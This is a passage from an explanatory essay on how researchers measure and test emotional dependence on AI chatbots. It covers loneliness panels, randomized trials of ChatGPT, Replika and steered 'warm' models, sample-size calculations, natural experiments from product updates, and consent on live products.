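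Scales of emotional dependence have a different problem. Psychologists wrote many of them about relationships between people. For *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, researchers took the questions on craving from a scale for close relationships, replaced the romantic partner with AI, and rewrote any question that still sounded romantic. Five experts then rated the new questions as relevant and clear. That is a sensible check on the wording, but only data on the teenagers' later lives could show whether those with high scores are any worse off.

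### One panel, two answers

The best example of an instrument changing the result comes from a year-long panel study. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes in any one survey. These purposes included companionship, regular conversation and advice on life decisions.

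A panel like this can test both directions of a relationship. In simplified form, with L for loneliness and C for social chatbot use, the analysis fits two equations:

L(next survey) = a·L(now) + b·C(now) + error

C(next survey) = c·C(now) + d·L(now) + error

If b is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their present loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more.

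Folk and Dunn first measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. Isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

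The first analysis alone would probably lead a reader to conclude that chatbots make people lonelier, while the second would suggest that lonely people use chatbots. Both may be right, since a person could feel more cut off emotionally while their sense of belonging and support stayed much the same. A stable measure also moves less in four months, which leaves less change to predict. And a result that misses statistical significance isn't evidence of no effect. Showing that the two measures disagree would require testing the difference between the two estimates.

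Measurement error could also have created the extra path. Suppose loneliness never changes, chatbots have no effect on it, and lonelier people use them more (a correlation of 0.3). If the loneliness question has a reliability of 0.5, adjusting for the first answer removes only part of the difference between lonely and less lonely people. The rest then appears as an effect of chatbot use, with a standardised b of about 0.11 in the first equation. With a reliability of 0.9, this false effect shrinks to about 0.03. Methods that compare people only with their own average avoid this problem, but a bad spell lasting several months could still create a similar false effect.

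The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use therefore looks stronger, since this link appeared with both measures. It is plausible that chatbot use also leads to loneliness, but this is much less certain. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. Other research doesn't settle the matter, though *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between use and loneliness in both directions.

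### More attached, but not more dependent

Researchers mostly from Microsoft also got different answers depending on what they asked, this time about people's bond with the AI. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports on 149 people who completed a five-week study in July and August 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day on personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi, while the other 60 carried on as usual. The two groups were similar in gender, previous AI use and self-reported mental health conditions, and everyone filled in weekly surveys.

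Agreement with a statement about feeling attached to the AI rose by an average of 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group. The 33-percentage-point difference had a very wide confidence interval, from 2 to 64. Scores on a longer questionnaire about dependence changed by almost the same amount in both groups, with a difference of −0.7 points (−12 to 10). The questionnaire covered over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. By the end, 13 of the 89 active users and 9 of the 60 comparison users reported at least one symptom, about 15% of each group.

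The 61% rise sounds larger than it is, because on a five-point scale a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" counts as a rise of 100%. At the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached. They were rating the assistant they had been given, while the comparison group rated AI agents in general, so the two groups weren't answering quite the same question. The analysis compared the groups on 20 measures, and at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, one would be expected to differ by chance. The difference in attachment only just met that threshold (p = 0.035). The rise in how empathetic people found the AI is much harder to attribute to chance.

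People evidently understood "attached" in different ways, too. Of the 45 active users whose attachment rose, 21 disagreed that they had developed an emotional attachment. They may have meant that they had come to like the assistant and would rather keep it. At the other extreme, one participant wrote about ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

A flat average on the dependence scale doesn't rule out a few people like that, or dependence that takes longer than five weeks to develop. But the study is decent evidence that attachment can grow while the other symptoms don't. Anyone who measured dependence with a question about attachment would have reported a problem that the longer questionnaire didn't find.

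The final survey had a similar split. Active users were more inclined than the others to call AI a primary source of emotional support (2.46 against 1.52 on a five-point scale). Both groups came close to strongly disagreeing that AI had become a primary source of social interaction and reduced their time with friends and family (1.34 and 1.25).

### Time with other people

Asking people whether a chatbot has reduced their social life requires them to judge cause and effect. Zhang and colleagues instead asked Character.AI users how much time per day, on average, they had spent with other people in person over the past week, with six options from under 10 minutes to over 3 hours. They collected the first surveys between September 2024 and September 2025 and followed up about a year later on average.

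The hypothesis was that chatbots displace human contact and that the loss of contact lowers wellbeing. At follow-up, people whose engagement with chatbots was one standard deviation higher spent 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, depending on how the researchers measured engagement. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the link between chatbot engagement and wellbeing that runs through reduced contact, about −0.02 standard deviations.

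This effect is small, and reduced contact explains less of the link than Zhang and colleagues suggest. If their estimates are taken at face value, it accounts for less than a third of the link. They attribute the link mainly to reduced contact because the remaining direct association was no longer statistically significant, but that association was still −0.05 or −0.06, at least twice the size of the path through reduced contact. The rest of the link could be due to chance, some other effect of chatbots, or a difference between users that the researchers didn't measure.

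The wellbeing score is also almost bound to be linked to social contact, because it averages six questions and three of them ask about loneliness, belonging and support from others. People with busy social lives will tend to score well on those three whatever their mood. Reporting the social questions separately from those on mood and life satisfaction would show how much of the result depends on this overlap.

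The question about contact can also miss changes in a person's social life outside work or school, because it counts time with classmates and coworkers. If Ruth works in a busy office, she would choose "more than 3 hours" in both January and June, even if she saw her friends less by June.

Only 37% of participants completed the follow-up, largely because about 60% of the original group had left the recruitment platform. Heavier chatbot users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone who took the first survey and 4.41 among those who took the second. This difference can easily be mistaken for a decline, but the people who returned had been less happy to begin with. Zhang and colleagues used each person's earlier answers to estimate their chance of returning, then adjusted for it. The adjustment probably helps, though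 it can't fully account for reasons for leaving that the first survey didn't ask about.

A survey of 1,500 young adults, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, seems to point the other way, as chatbot users were more likely to talk to friends and family. The two results are compatible because the survey compared users with non-users, while the other result came from comparing heavily engaged users of a companion platform with less engaged ones. People who like to talk things over may do so with both friends and chatbots, while those most absorbed in a companion app spend less time with other people.

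The survey of young adults is evidence against the idea that people turn to chatbots only when they have nobody else. But a single survey can't show whether chatbots are replacing time with friends, because someone who used to talk to friends every day and now does so once a week still talks to friends.

### Diaries, phones, friends and health records

All of these studies relied on questionnaires, which take a few minutes, can reach thousands of people, and let participants skip questions they find intrusive. But the accuracy of the answers depends on memory and honesty. Few people could say accurately how many minutes a day they spent with others last week, and someone who is embarrassed about their chatbot use may understate it.

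A daily diary relies less on memory. If Ruth recorded each evening which friends she had seen, her withdrawal would be obvious by May. But six months of daily entries means writing about 180 of them, and people are probably most likely to miss the days when they feel worst, so the diary would overstate their wellbeing. Being asked about friends every night might also prompt Ruth to phone one. A week of entries every two months would need only about 21 over the same period and would still pick up a change as large as hers. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeated in-the-moment surveys for future work, partly because two surveys a year apart can't show how chatbot use and wellbeing affect each other in between.

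Phone sensing takes almost no effort from participants once it is running. With their permission, an app can record movements, calls and screen use without relying on their memory. But it tracks the phone more accurately than it tracks the owner. If Ruth's phone stays at home all evening, she could have been alone or had guests for dinner. Phone sensing is also far more intrusive than a diary, because location data can reveal where someone worships or receives medical treatment, and call records include friends who never agreed to take part.

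Friends and relatives can report things the user hasn't noticed or won't admit. A friend would know that Ruth had cancelled four times in a row, but each friend sees only part of her life, and the people who have withdrawn most may have nobody to nominate. Friends may also not know about the chatbot. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* reports that 63.3% of those who used chatbots for mental health advice hadn't told family, friends or anyone else they trusted. Interviewing a friend could reveal the user's chatbot use, so researchers would do better to ask how the person has been without mentioning the assistant.

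Health records provide dated diagnoses and prescriptions with no effort from the patient, but they are among the most sensitive data a study could hold, and they capture treatment more reliably than illness. If an assistant persuades a depressed user to see a doctor, a new diagnosis appears in the record just as the user begins to improve. A user who relies on the assistant instead of a doctor can get worse without any diagnosis being recorded. Records are more useful for severe events, such as hospital admissions, but these are rare, so a study would need a very large number of participants to observe enough of them.

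For withdrawal like Ruth's, a short questionnaire with occasional weeks of diary entries seems the best compromise. Researchers could then use sensing or interviews with friends to check the answers of a smaller group willing to accept the intrusion.

### Dependence, addiction or ordinary attachment

Better instruments won't help much if researchers disagree about what a high score means. Some treat heavy emotional use of chatbots as a behavioural addiction, a category that includes gambling disorder, while others think the evidence doesn't justify calling it an addiction.

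*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The reviewers checked what 12 studies of social robots and chatbots had measured against strict psychological definitions. They found that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

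This argument depends mostly on how attachment and problematic use are defined. In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and is upset by separation. Liking a chatbot or using it every day isn't enough to count as attachment. Relying on one for reassurance counts as problematic use only if the person has lost control of the habit or it is harming the rest of their life.

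The labels can differ greatly from the evidence. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot, but neither figure measures control or harm.

The review has its own weaknesses. The records of the original literature search didn't survive, so the team had to verify its sources again, and the review doesn't present the 12 studies as exhaustive. It also covers research from as far back as 2010, when chatbots were very different products. Most importantly, its conclusion is about what researchers have demonstrated. If few studies have measured impairment properly, we would expect a lack of proof whether or not the disorder exists.

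*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) argues more directly against the addiction label. It counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warns against treating intensive or habitual use as an illness. It argues that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. Adapting existing scales risks circularity, because a researcher who replaces "drinking" with "using ChatGPT" in an alcohol questionnaire will find some people with high scores whether or not the condition exists.

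By contrast, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat chatbot addiction as a real problem worth describing. They analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums in which people described their own addictive use. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that the symptoms matched established criteria for behavioural addiction. Chatbots dominated some users' thoughts at the expense of other activities, and some users had tried to stop and failed.

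These accounts describe the lost control and neglected responsibilities that sceptics want as evidence, so it would be hard to claim that nobody has such a problem. They can't show how common it is, because the researchers selected posts about addictive use and no clinician examined the people who wrote them. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes that addictive engagement could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. It is a viewpoint article, so its proposal is better read as a hypothesis to test.

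Distress at losing a chatbot is the most contested symptom. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reacted with grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) likens this to withdrawal, but says it may not amount to a diagnosis. People also grieve when a friend moves away, though, and that isn't considered withdrawal. Seeing whether another chatbot helps might be one way to tell the two apart. It should ease a craving for chatbots in general, but might not ease grief for a particular companion.

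The scales also often fail to separate needing an assistant emotionally from needing it to get things done. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires built from addiction symptoms may confound the two. For example, the eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* covers excessive trust in a chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without it. A student who can no longer write an essay unaided could get the same total score as one who can't sleep without talking to a companion chatbot. The scale in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is more informative. Its 20 questions are grouped into loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, use to change one's mood, and negative effects,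 so researchers can report the four scores separately and see which of them changes.

The sceptics are right that there is currently no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots (*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, 2026). The underlying research is also thin. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies in the area and judged that 16 provided weaker evidence and six moderate evidence.

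Symptoms of dependence may matter more than hours of use. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes a survey of 404 people in which problematic use statistically accounted for a link between longer sessions and loneliness. The survey measured people only once, so the loneliness may have come first. A panel study could give better evidence by following people who use an assistant equally often but have different dependence scores. If the scores identify a real disorder, high scorers should go on to lose more sleep, work or friends than low scorers.

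## Testing whether the assistant caused the change

Even if people with high dependence scores later lost friends, the assistant might not be the cause. A divorce, for example, could lead someone to talk to a chatbot every night and also to stop seeing people. The divorce would then be a confounder, a common cause of the chatbot habit and the loneliness, even if neither caused the other. The loneliness may also have come first and led the person to use the chatbot, which is reverse causation. The 12-month panel that Hedrih describes found signs of influence in both directions, and a longer panel would still have confounders.

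The problem is easier to see with two scores for each person. Let Y₁ be someone's loneliness if they use a chatbot and Y₀ their loneliness if they don't. Only one of the two ever happens. With E standing for an average, a comparison of users with non-users gives

observed difference = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | user] + (E[Y₀ | user] − E[Y₀ | non-user])

The first term is the chatbot's effect on its users, and the second is the gap that would have existed anyway. Suppose users average 21 on a loneliness scale and non-users 17. If the users would have averaged 20 without the chatbot, the chatbot accounts for one point of the four-point gap. But the 20 is a guess, because nobody observed the users without the chatbot.

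If researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not, the two groups would have been equally lonely without it, apart from chance differences, so the second term drops out. Random assignment accounts even for causes that nobody thought to measure, but not for choices participants make afterwards, such as how long to talk or whether to quit the study. A trial also estimates an average effect, so it can't show whether an assistant harmed Ruth.

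### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran what is probably the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness. They gave ChatGPT accounts to 2,539 US adults and randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or any topic they liked), making nine groups. Participants received a prompt every day for 28 days and had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes each day. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Of the people enrolled, 981 completed the trial.

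The version published in March 2025 reported that, at average levels of use, people who had personal conversations ended up lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice looked better than text, although its advantage faded among people who talked for longer. The updated version finds no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse whatever their condition.

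The updated conclusion is easier to believe. The study compared two voices with text and two conversation types with open-ended chat on four outcomes, which makes 16 comparisons. The March version also tested whether each difference depended on time spent, which brings the total to 32. If nothing had any effect, we would still expect one or two of the 32 to reach p < 0.05, and the researchers also explored many personal characteristics.

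Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so finding no significant effect doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the time of year. They mention holidays as one possible influence.

The trial also lost 61% of its participants, falling from 2,539 people to 981. Some left, and the researchers excluded others who skipped three days in a row, sent too few messages or strayed from their assigned mode. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the people who remained may have differed between groups. If the neutral voice had put off lonely people especially, those who stayed with it would have looked less lonely than the other groups even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

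When the March version compared first and last scores for dependence and problematic use, it took the first scores from the survey at the end of the first week, so that participants would already have used their assigned chatbot. The comparison would therefore have missed an effect that appeared within days and then held steady.

A later analysis of the same 981 people did find an effect on a different outcome. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a month of daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans for discussing personal issues, but only when the conversations were personal. Because the study assigned topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations change whom people want to confide in. The analysis doesn't show that anyone acted on the preference, and the updated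 results on socialising give no sign that they did within the month.

### Why time spent is not a dose

The trial's most discussed finding, the link between heavier use and worse outcomes, doesn't rest on random assignment. The researchers required at least five minutes of use a day and let participants choose whether to do more, and the average was about 5.3 minutes. Those who went well beyond the minimum may have done so because they were having a bad month. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, co-author Cathy Mengying Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily have negative consequences.

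The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but can't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week. A break-up could make someone lonelier by the fourth week and also lead them to talk to the chatbot more in the meantime. Even if the extra talking relieved some of the loneliness, heavy users could still finish lonelier than everyone else, and it would look as if the chatbot had made them lonelier.

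Adjusting for time spent can also bias an otherwise valid comparison between assigned groups. Suppose neither voice nor text affects loneliness, and half the people in each group have a lonely month for unrelated reasons. Text users spend 10 minutes a day with the assistant if they are lonely and 5 if they are not. Voice is more pleasant, so its users spend 5 minutes longer, which is 15 minutes if they are lonely and 10 if they are not. Among people who spent 10 minutes a day, all the text users were lonely and none of the voice users were, so voice would wrongly appear to protect people from loneliness.

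The March version's models controlled for time spent, and participants spent more time with the voices. The error in this example would make text look worse than voice, as that version reported. This is a good reason to prefer a plain comparison of everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, though it doesn't prove that the adjustment produced the result. The researchers also had to estimate text users' time from their messages, so time wasn't measured the same way for text and voice.

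To find out what heavier use does, researchers would have to assign it, for instance by asking one group to talk to the assistant for 5 minutes a day and another for 40. They would still compare the groups as assigned, even if people ignored the instruction.

### A month with warmer and colder models

The December 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues varied the assistant's behaviour more precisely. The researchers trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", and used it at five strengths. At the high end, the model showed emotion, claimed lived experience and signalled that it cared about the relationship. At the low end, it was cold and formal. Simulated requests to change the model's manner had little effect, so participants couldn't easily change their assigned condition by asking the model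 to behave differently.

The study also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Sessions lasted 5 to 10 minutes. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished the month, and dropout rates didn't differ between conditions.

The warm models' advantage in mood averaged about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale and shrank over repeated sessions. People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold models in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because they had grown to like the cold models more. A company that tested a new personality for only one session would greatly overestimate its lasting appeal.

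After the month, average emotional health was the same for users of warm and cold models, to within about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. That range excludes all but very small average effects, which makes this null result much more informative than most. But both groups spent the month talking to an AI, so the comparison measures only the effect of the model's warmth, not the effect of talking to an AI.

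The topic of conversation made a small difference to emotional health. People who discussed emotional matters finished 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy (95% confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01), a difference that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

A second study by the same team makes it doubtful that this result shows confiding in an AI is harmful. In it, 1,506 people had one session, and about 87% of them returned for a follow-up survey a month later. People in the first study who had discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than those who returned, while people who had discussed their feelings for a month had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more beneficial rather than done direct harm. However, people weren't randomly assigned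 to the two studies, so the comparison has the weaknesses of any observational one. It's also unclear why discussing public policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

The assigned conditions had clearer effects on attachment. Relationship-seeking models made people more likely to come to want the AI more while liking it less, with roughly one extra case for every 23 people exposed to a warm model instead of a cold one. So a month was long enough to change how people felt about the AI, although their feelings in general changed little.

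### Replika against word games, counselling and strangers

Two trials of the companion app Replika seem to contradict each other. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in daily screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after the first and second weeks, but not at the end.

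*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a trial by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo with 120 severely lonely Chinese students. Half followed a detailed plan of conversations with Replika, and the others had counselling services, health events and teachers who monitored them. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and less socially anxious.

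Both results could be right, because the trials differed in almost everything except the app. A severely lonely student has far more room to improve than an average adult recruited online. Regression to the mean would affect both groups of students, so it can't explain the difference between them. The students' plan also lasted months and included regular emotional disclosure and psychological assessments. Sharing feelings on a schedule might help whether or not a chatbot replies, so the trial tested the whole programme, not Replika alone. The students also reported their own loneliness and probably knew which group was supposed to improve.

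The claim that AI companions relieve loneliness is incomplete without a comparison group, and the choice of that group matters at least as much as the choice of population. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another trial, loneliness fell less among people who texted a chatbot every day than among people who texted a randomly chosen human peer. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* identifies this as a preregistered study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues. The human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

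A company deciding how its assistant should behave can usefully compare it with another version of the assistant. Someone asking whether Ruth would have been better off without it should instead compare her evenings with the assistant to whatever she would otherwise have done with them. The answer could easily differ depending on whether, say, she would have phoned a friend or watched television.

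Participants' use of other chatbots also complicates the comparison. People in the word-game group could still confide in ChatGPT, and if many did, the two groups would have been more alike than the researchers intended. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, adjusted its results for use of other chatbots to check for this. The main results held, and no effect of an assigned condition gained or lost significance at p < 0.05. This is reassuring, but people's use of other chatbots may itself depend on which version they were given, so the check has the same weakness as adjusting for time spent.

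Trials also usually assign people to support they haven't chosen. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated AI support as better than human support only if they had wanted the AI. Average results from trials of ordinary volunteers may therefore not apply to people who seek out a chatbot. If researchers record preferences before assignment, as Shi and colleagues did, they can report results separately for people who wanted an AI and people who wanted a human.

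Finally, models go out of date quickly. According to Lu and Guo, Replika generated its replies with GPT-3. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal workings they could alter, so they used one far smaller than the best available in 2025. A month of conversation with either may affect people less than a month with the models they use now.

### How many people a trial needs

Small trials can miss effects that matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups at p < 0.05, a trial needs about

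n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each. For d = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect, that is roughly 390 per group. For d = 0.06, the difference between emotional and political conversations, it's about 4,400. Turning the formula round gives the smallest effect that each trial could reliably have found from its final scores alone.

| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
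|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI | One mode with another | About 327 | 0.22 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional with political topics | About 910 | 0.13 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika with word games | About 78 | 0.45 |
| Lu and Guo | Replika with usual support | About 60 | 0.51 |

Guingrich and Graziano's trial could therefore have missed a fairly large effect. Their result makes it unlikely that three weeks of Replika transforms most people's social lives, but it's compatible with a moderate benefit or harm. The MIT and OpenAI trial was also too small to detect a difference of 0.06, so its result doesn't rule one out.

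Measuring everyone's loneliness before the trial makes the trial more sensitive, because much of the variation at the end was there at the start. If the correlation between first and last scores is ρ, the required number of people per group falls to about 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) ÷ d². The width of Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval implies that their adjustment improved precision about as much as a correlation of 0.84 would. That lowers the required number from 4,400 to around 1,300 per group, still more than they had. If the true difference was 0.06, they had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting it, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it heavily.

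All of this concerns averages, but severe dependence is rare. If 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, and a new model doubled that share, a trial would need nearly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Academic teams rarely recruit that many people, but a large AI company has enough users to fill many such trials.

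### Taking the assistant away

Most adults who might join a trial already use AI, so researchers can't easily give them their first assistant. Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments introducing people to AI can only show its effects on new adopters. They instead recruited regular ChatGPT users, blocked more than thirty AI assistants on their browsers, and paid them $40 a week not to use them.

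The comparison group gave up AI for one day, so both groups had agreed to the same kind of sacrifice. This was meant to limit dropouts and to stop people from guessing which answers the researchers wanted. People who gave up AI for the full two weeks reported a growing advantage over the comparison group in daily social interactions. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. The full-period group didn't work significantly longer or shorter hours.

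Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because 76% of the group that had stopped using AI for two weeks answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the other group. If people who had found giving up AI worthwhile were more likely to respond, the benefit would look larger than it was.

The most dependent users were probably missing from the study, because anyone who couldn't face two weeks without ChatGPT would presumably have turned down the $40 a week offered for giving it up. Removing an assistant also may not reverse the effects of adopting it. For example, someone who drifted away from friends over two years of using an assistant may not regain those friendships in two weeks without it.

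A gentler approach is to encourage a random half of users to cut down, for example with a weekly reminder or a default time limit, and let them ignore it. The comparison is between everyone encouraged and everyone else, whatever they did. Dividing the difference in loneliness by the difference in use then estimates the effect of use among the people whom the encouragement changed:

effect per minute = (difference in loneliness) ÷ (difference in daily minutes)

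This method is valid only if the encouragement affects loneliness solely by reducing use. A reminder such as "why not call a friend?" would violate this condition, because it might prompt a call even if the person kept using the assistant as much as before.

Reminding people to use the assistant less is inexpensive and fairly safe, but testing the effect requires very large samples. Suppose cutting down would reduce loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, and one person in five cuts down because of the reminder. The average effect across everyone reminded is then 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 9,800 people per group, compared with 390 if everyone responded. The estimate also wouldn't apply to people who ignore the reminders, who may be those with the most serious problem.

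### Staggered releases and sudden changes

Companies alter their assistants constantly, and sometimes a change reaches one group of users before another. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) took advantage of a case like this. The petition site Change.org gave users in the US, Great Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

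effect = (change in the early countries) − (change in Australia)

Subtracting Australia's change removes anything that affected all four countries over the same weeks. The researchers also estimated the effect week by week. In a study of dependence, weekly estimates could show whether a difference grew with time.

The method assumes that without the tool, the early countries and Australia would have changed by the same amount. That may be reasonable for petitions, but it is risky for loneliness. An eleven-week gap during the northern winter falls in the Australian summer, when people's social lives may be changing in the opposite direction. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which accounts get a feature first, so that both groups include people in every country. It would also need to survey some of these people about their lives before the release.

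Without staggered access, researchers can match similar users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Replika users on Reddit with similar people and compared how their posts changed. The effects were mixed, and included more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But matching can only balance what appears in people's posts. If someone downloads a companion app in the week a relationship ends, and has never mentioned the relationship on Reddit, they will be matched with someone who didn't go through a breakup.

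Sudden product changes offer another test because they reach people in very different circumstances at the same time. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed a sense of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

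It's hard to doubt that the updates caused distress, because posters wrote about the change itself and the rise in distress followed immediately. An earlier working paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), had found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Emotional dependence partly means that losing the assistant causes distress, so a sudden loss tests it almost directly.

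The percentages can't show how many users were affected, because they are shares of posts, not people. If a forum normally had 100 posts, 13 of them negative, and the update brought in 40 extra complaints, the negative share would rise from 13% to 38% even if no regular poster had changed their tone. De Freitas also notes that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average, and that language is not a clinical assessment.

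The ChatGPT change was a weaker natural experiment than Replika's. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, so people could prepare for it or start worrying. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option after protests and set its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. The most attached users presumably returned to GPT-4o, so comparing them with those who stayed on GPT-5 would mix the effect of the model with the reasons for choosing it.

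These shocks also don't show whether people had been better or worse off while they had the companion. Their grief at losing it doesn't rule out that it did them good. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same users' loneliness before the update and again months later, when the anger had passed.

### Consent on a live product

The trials described so far used volunteers who knew they were in a study. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, gave participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm, and ended with a long debriefing about relationships with AI. Participants used the button only for technical problems, which is mildly reassuring. But someone whose friendships are slowly lapsing has no particular moment to press a button, so a trial also needs scheduled checks on how participants are doing.

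Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users without asking each user's permission. This seems fine for the wording of a menu, but it's much harder to defend when the company is testing whether one version makes people lonelier, because users can't weigh a risk they haven't heard about, and some of them will be children or in crisis. Including permission in the terms of service wouldn't help much, because few people would know they had given it.

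Asking for consent weakens the evidence, because people who agree to take part may be more stable than those who refuse, and people who know that researchers will read their chats may confide less. Guingrich and Graziano dealt with the second problem by waiting until the final interview to ask whether they could collect participants' conversations. Participants had already consented to the trial itself, and they could refuse to share their chats after seeing what was in them. Waiting is a reasonable way to get consent for collecting conversations, but it would be wrong to wait until after the trial to ask people to accept its risks.

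A company could invite users to join a standing research group, telling them that their assistant's behaviour may vary and that the company will survey them regularly. It would then randomly assign each participant a version of the assistant without saying which one. Participants would know roughly what to expect, but not enough to bias their answers. Independent reviewers could monitor the results and stop the trial if users of one version started to do badly.

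Some experiments would still be unacceptable, such as making an assistant more possessive to see how many people become dependent, because they expose people to a harm the researchers expect. Removing a suspected harmful feature for half the participants tests the same idea with less risk. Removal can also hurt people, as the reaction to Replika's update showed, so researchers should probably remove the feature gradually for people who rely heavily on the assistant, and make human support available. Excluding these people would be safer, but the trial would then provide little evidence about the group that prompted the concern.

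Random assignment is easiest to justify when a company has already decided to make a change but can't deliver it to everyone at once. Some users have to wait anyway, and choosing them by lottery needn't make anyone wait longer than they otherwise would.

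## What following a person does to their privacy

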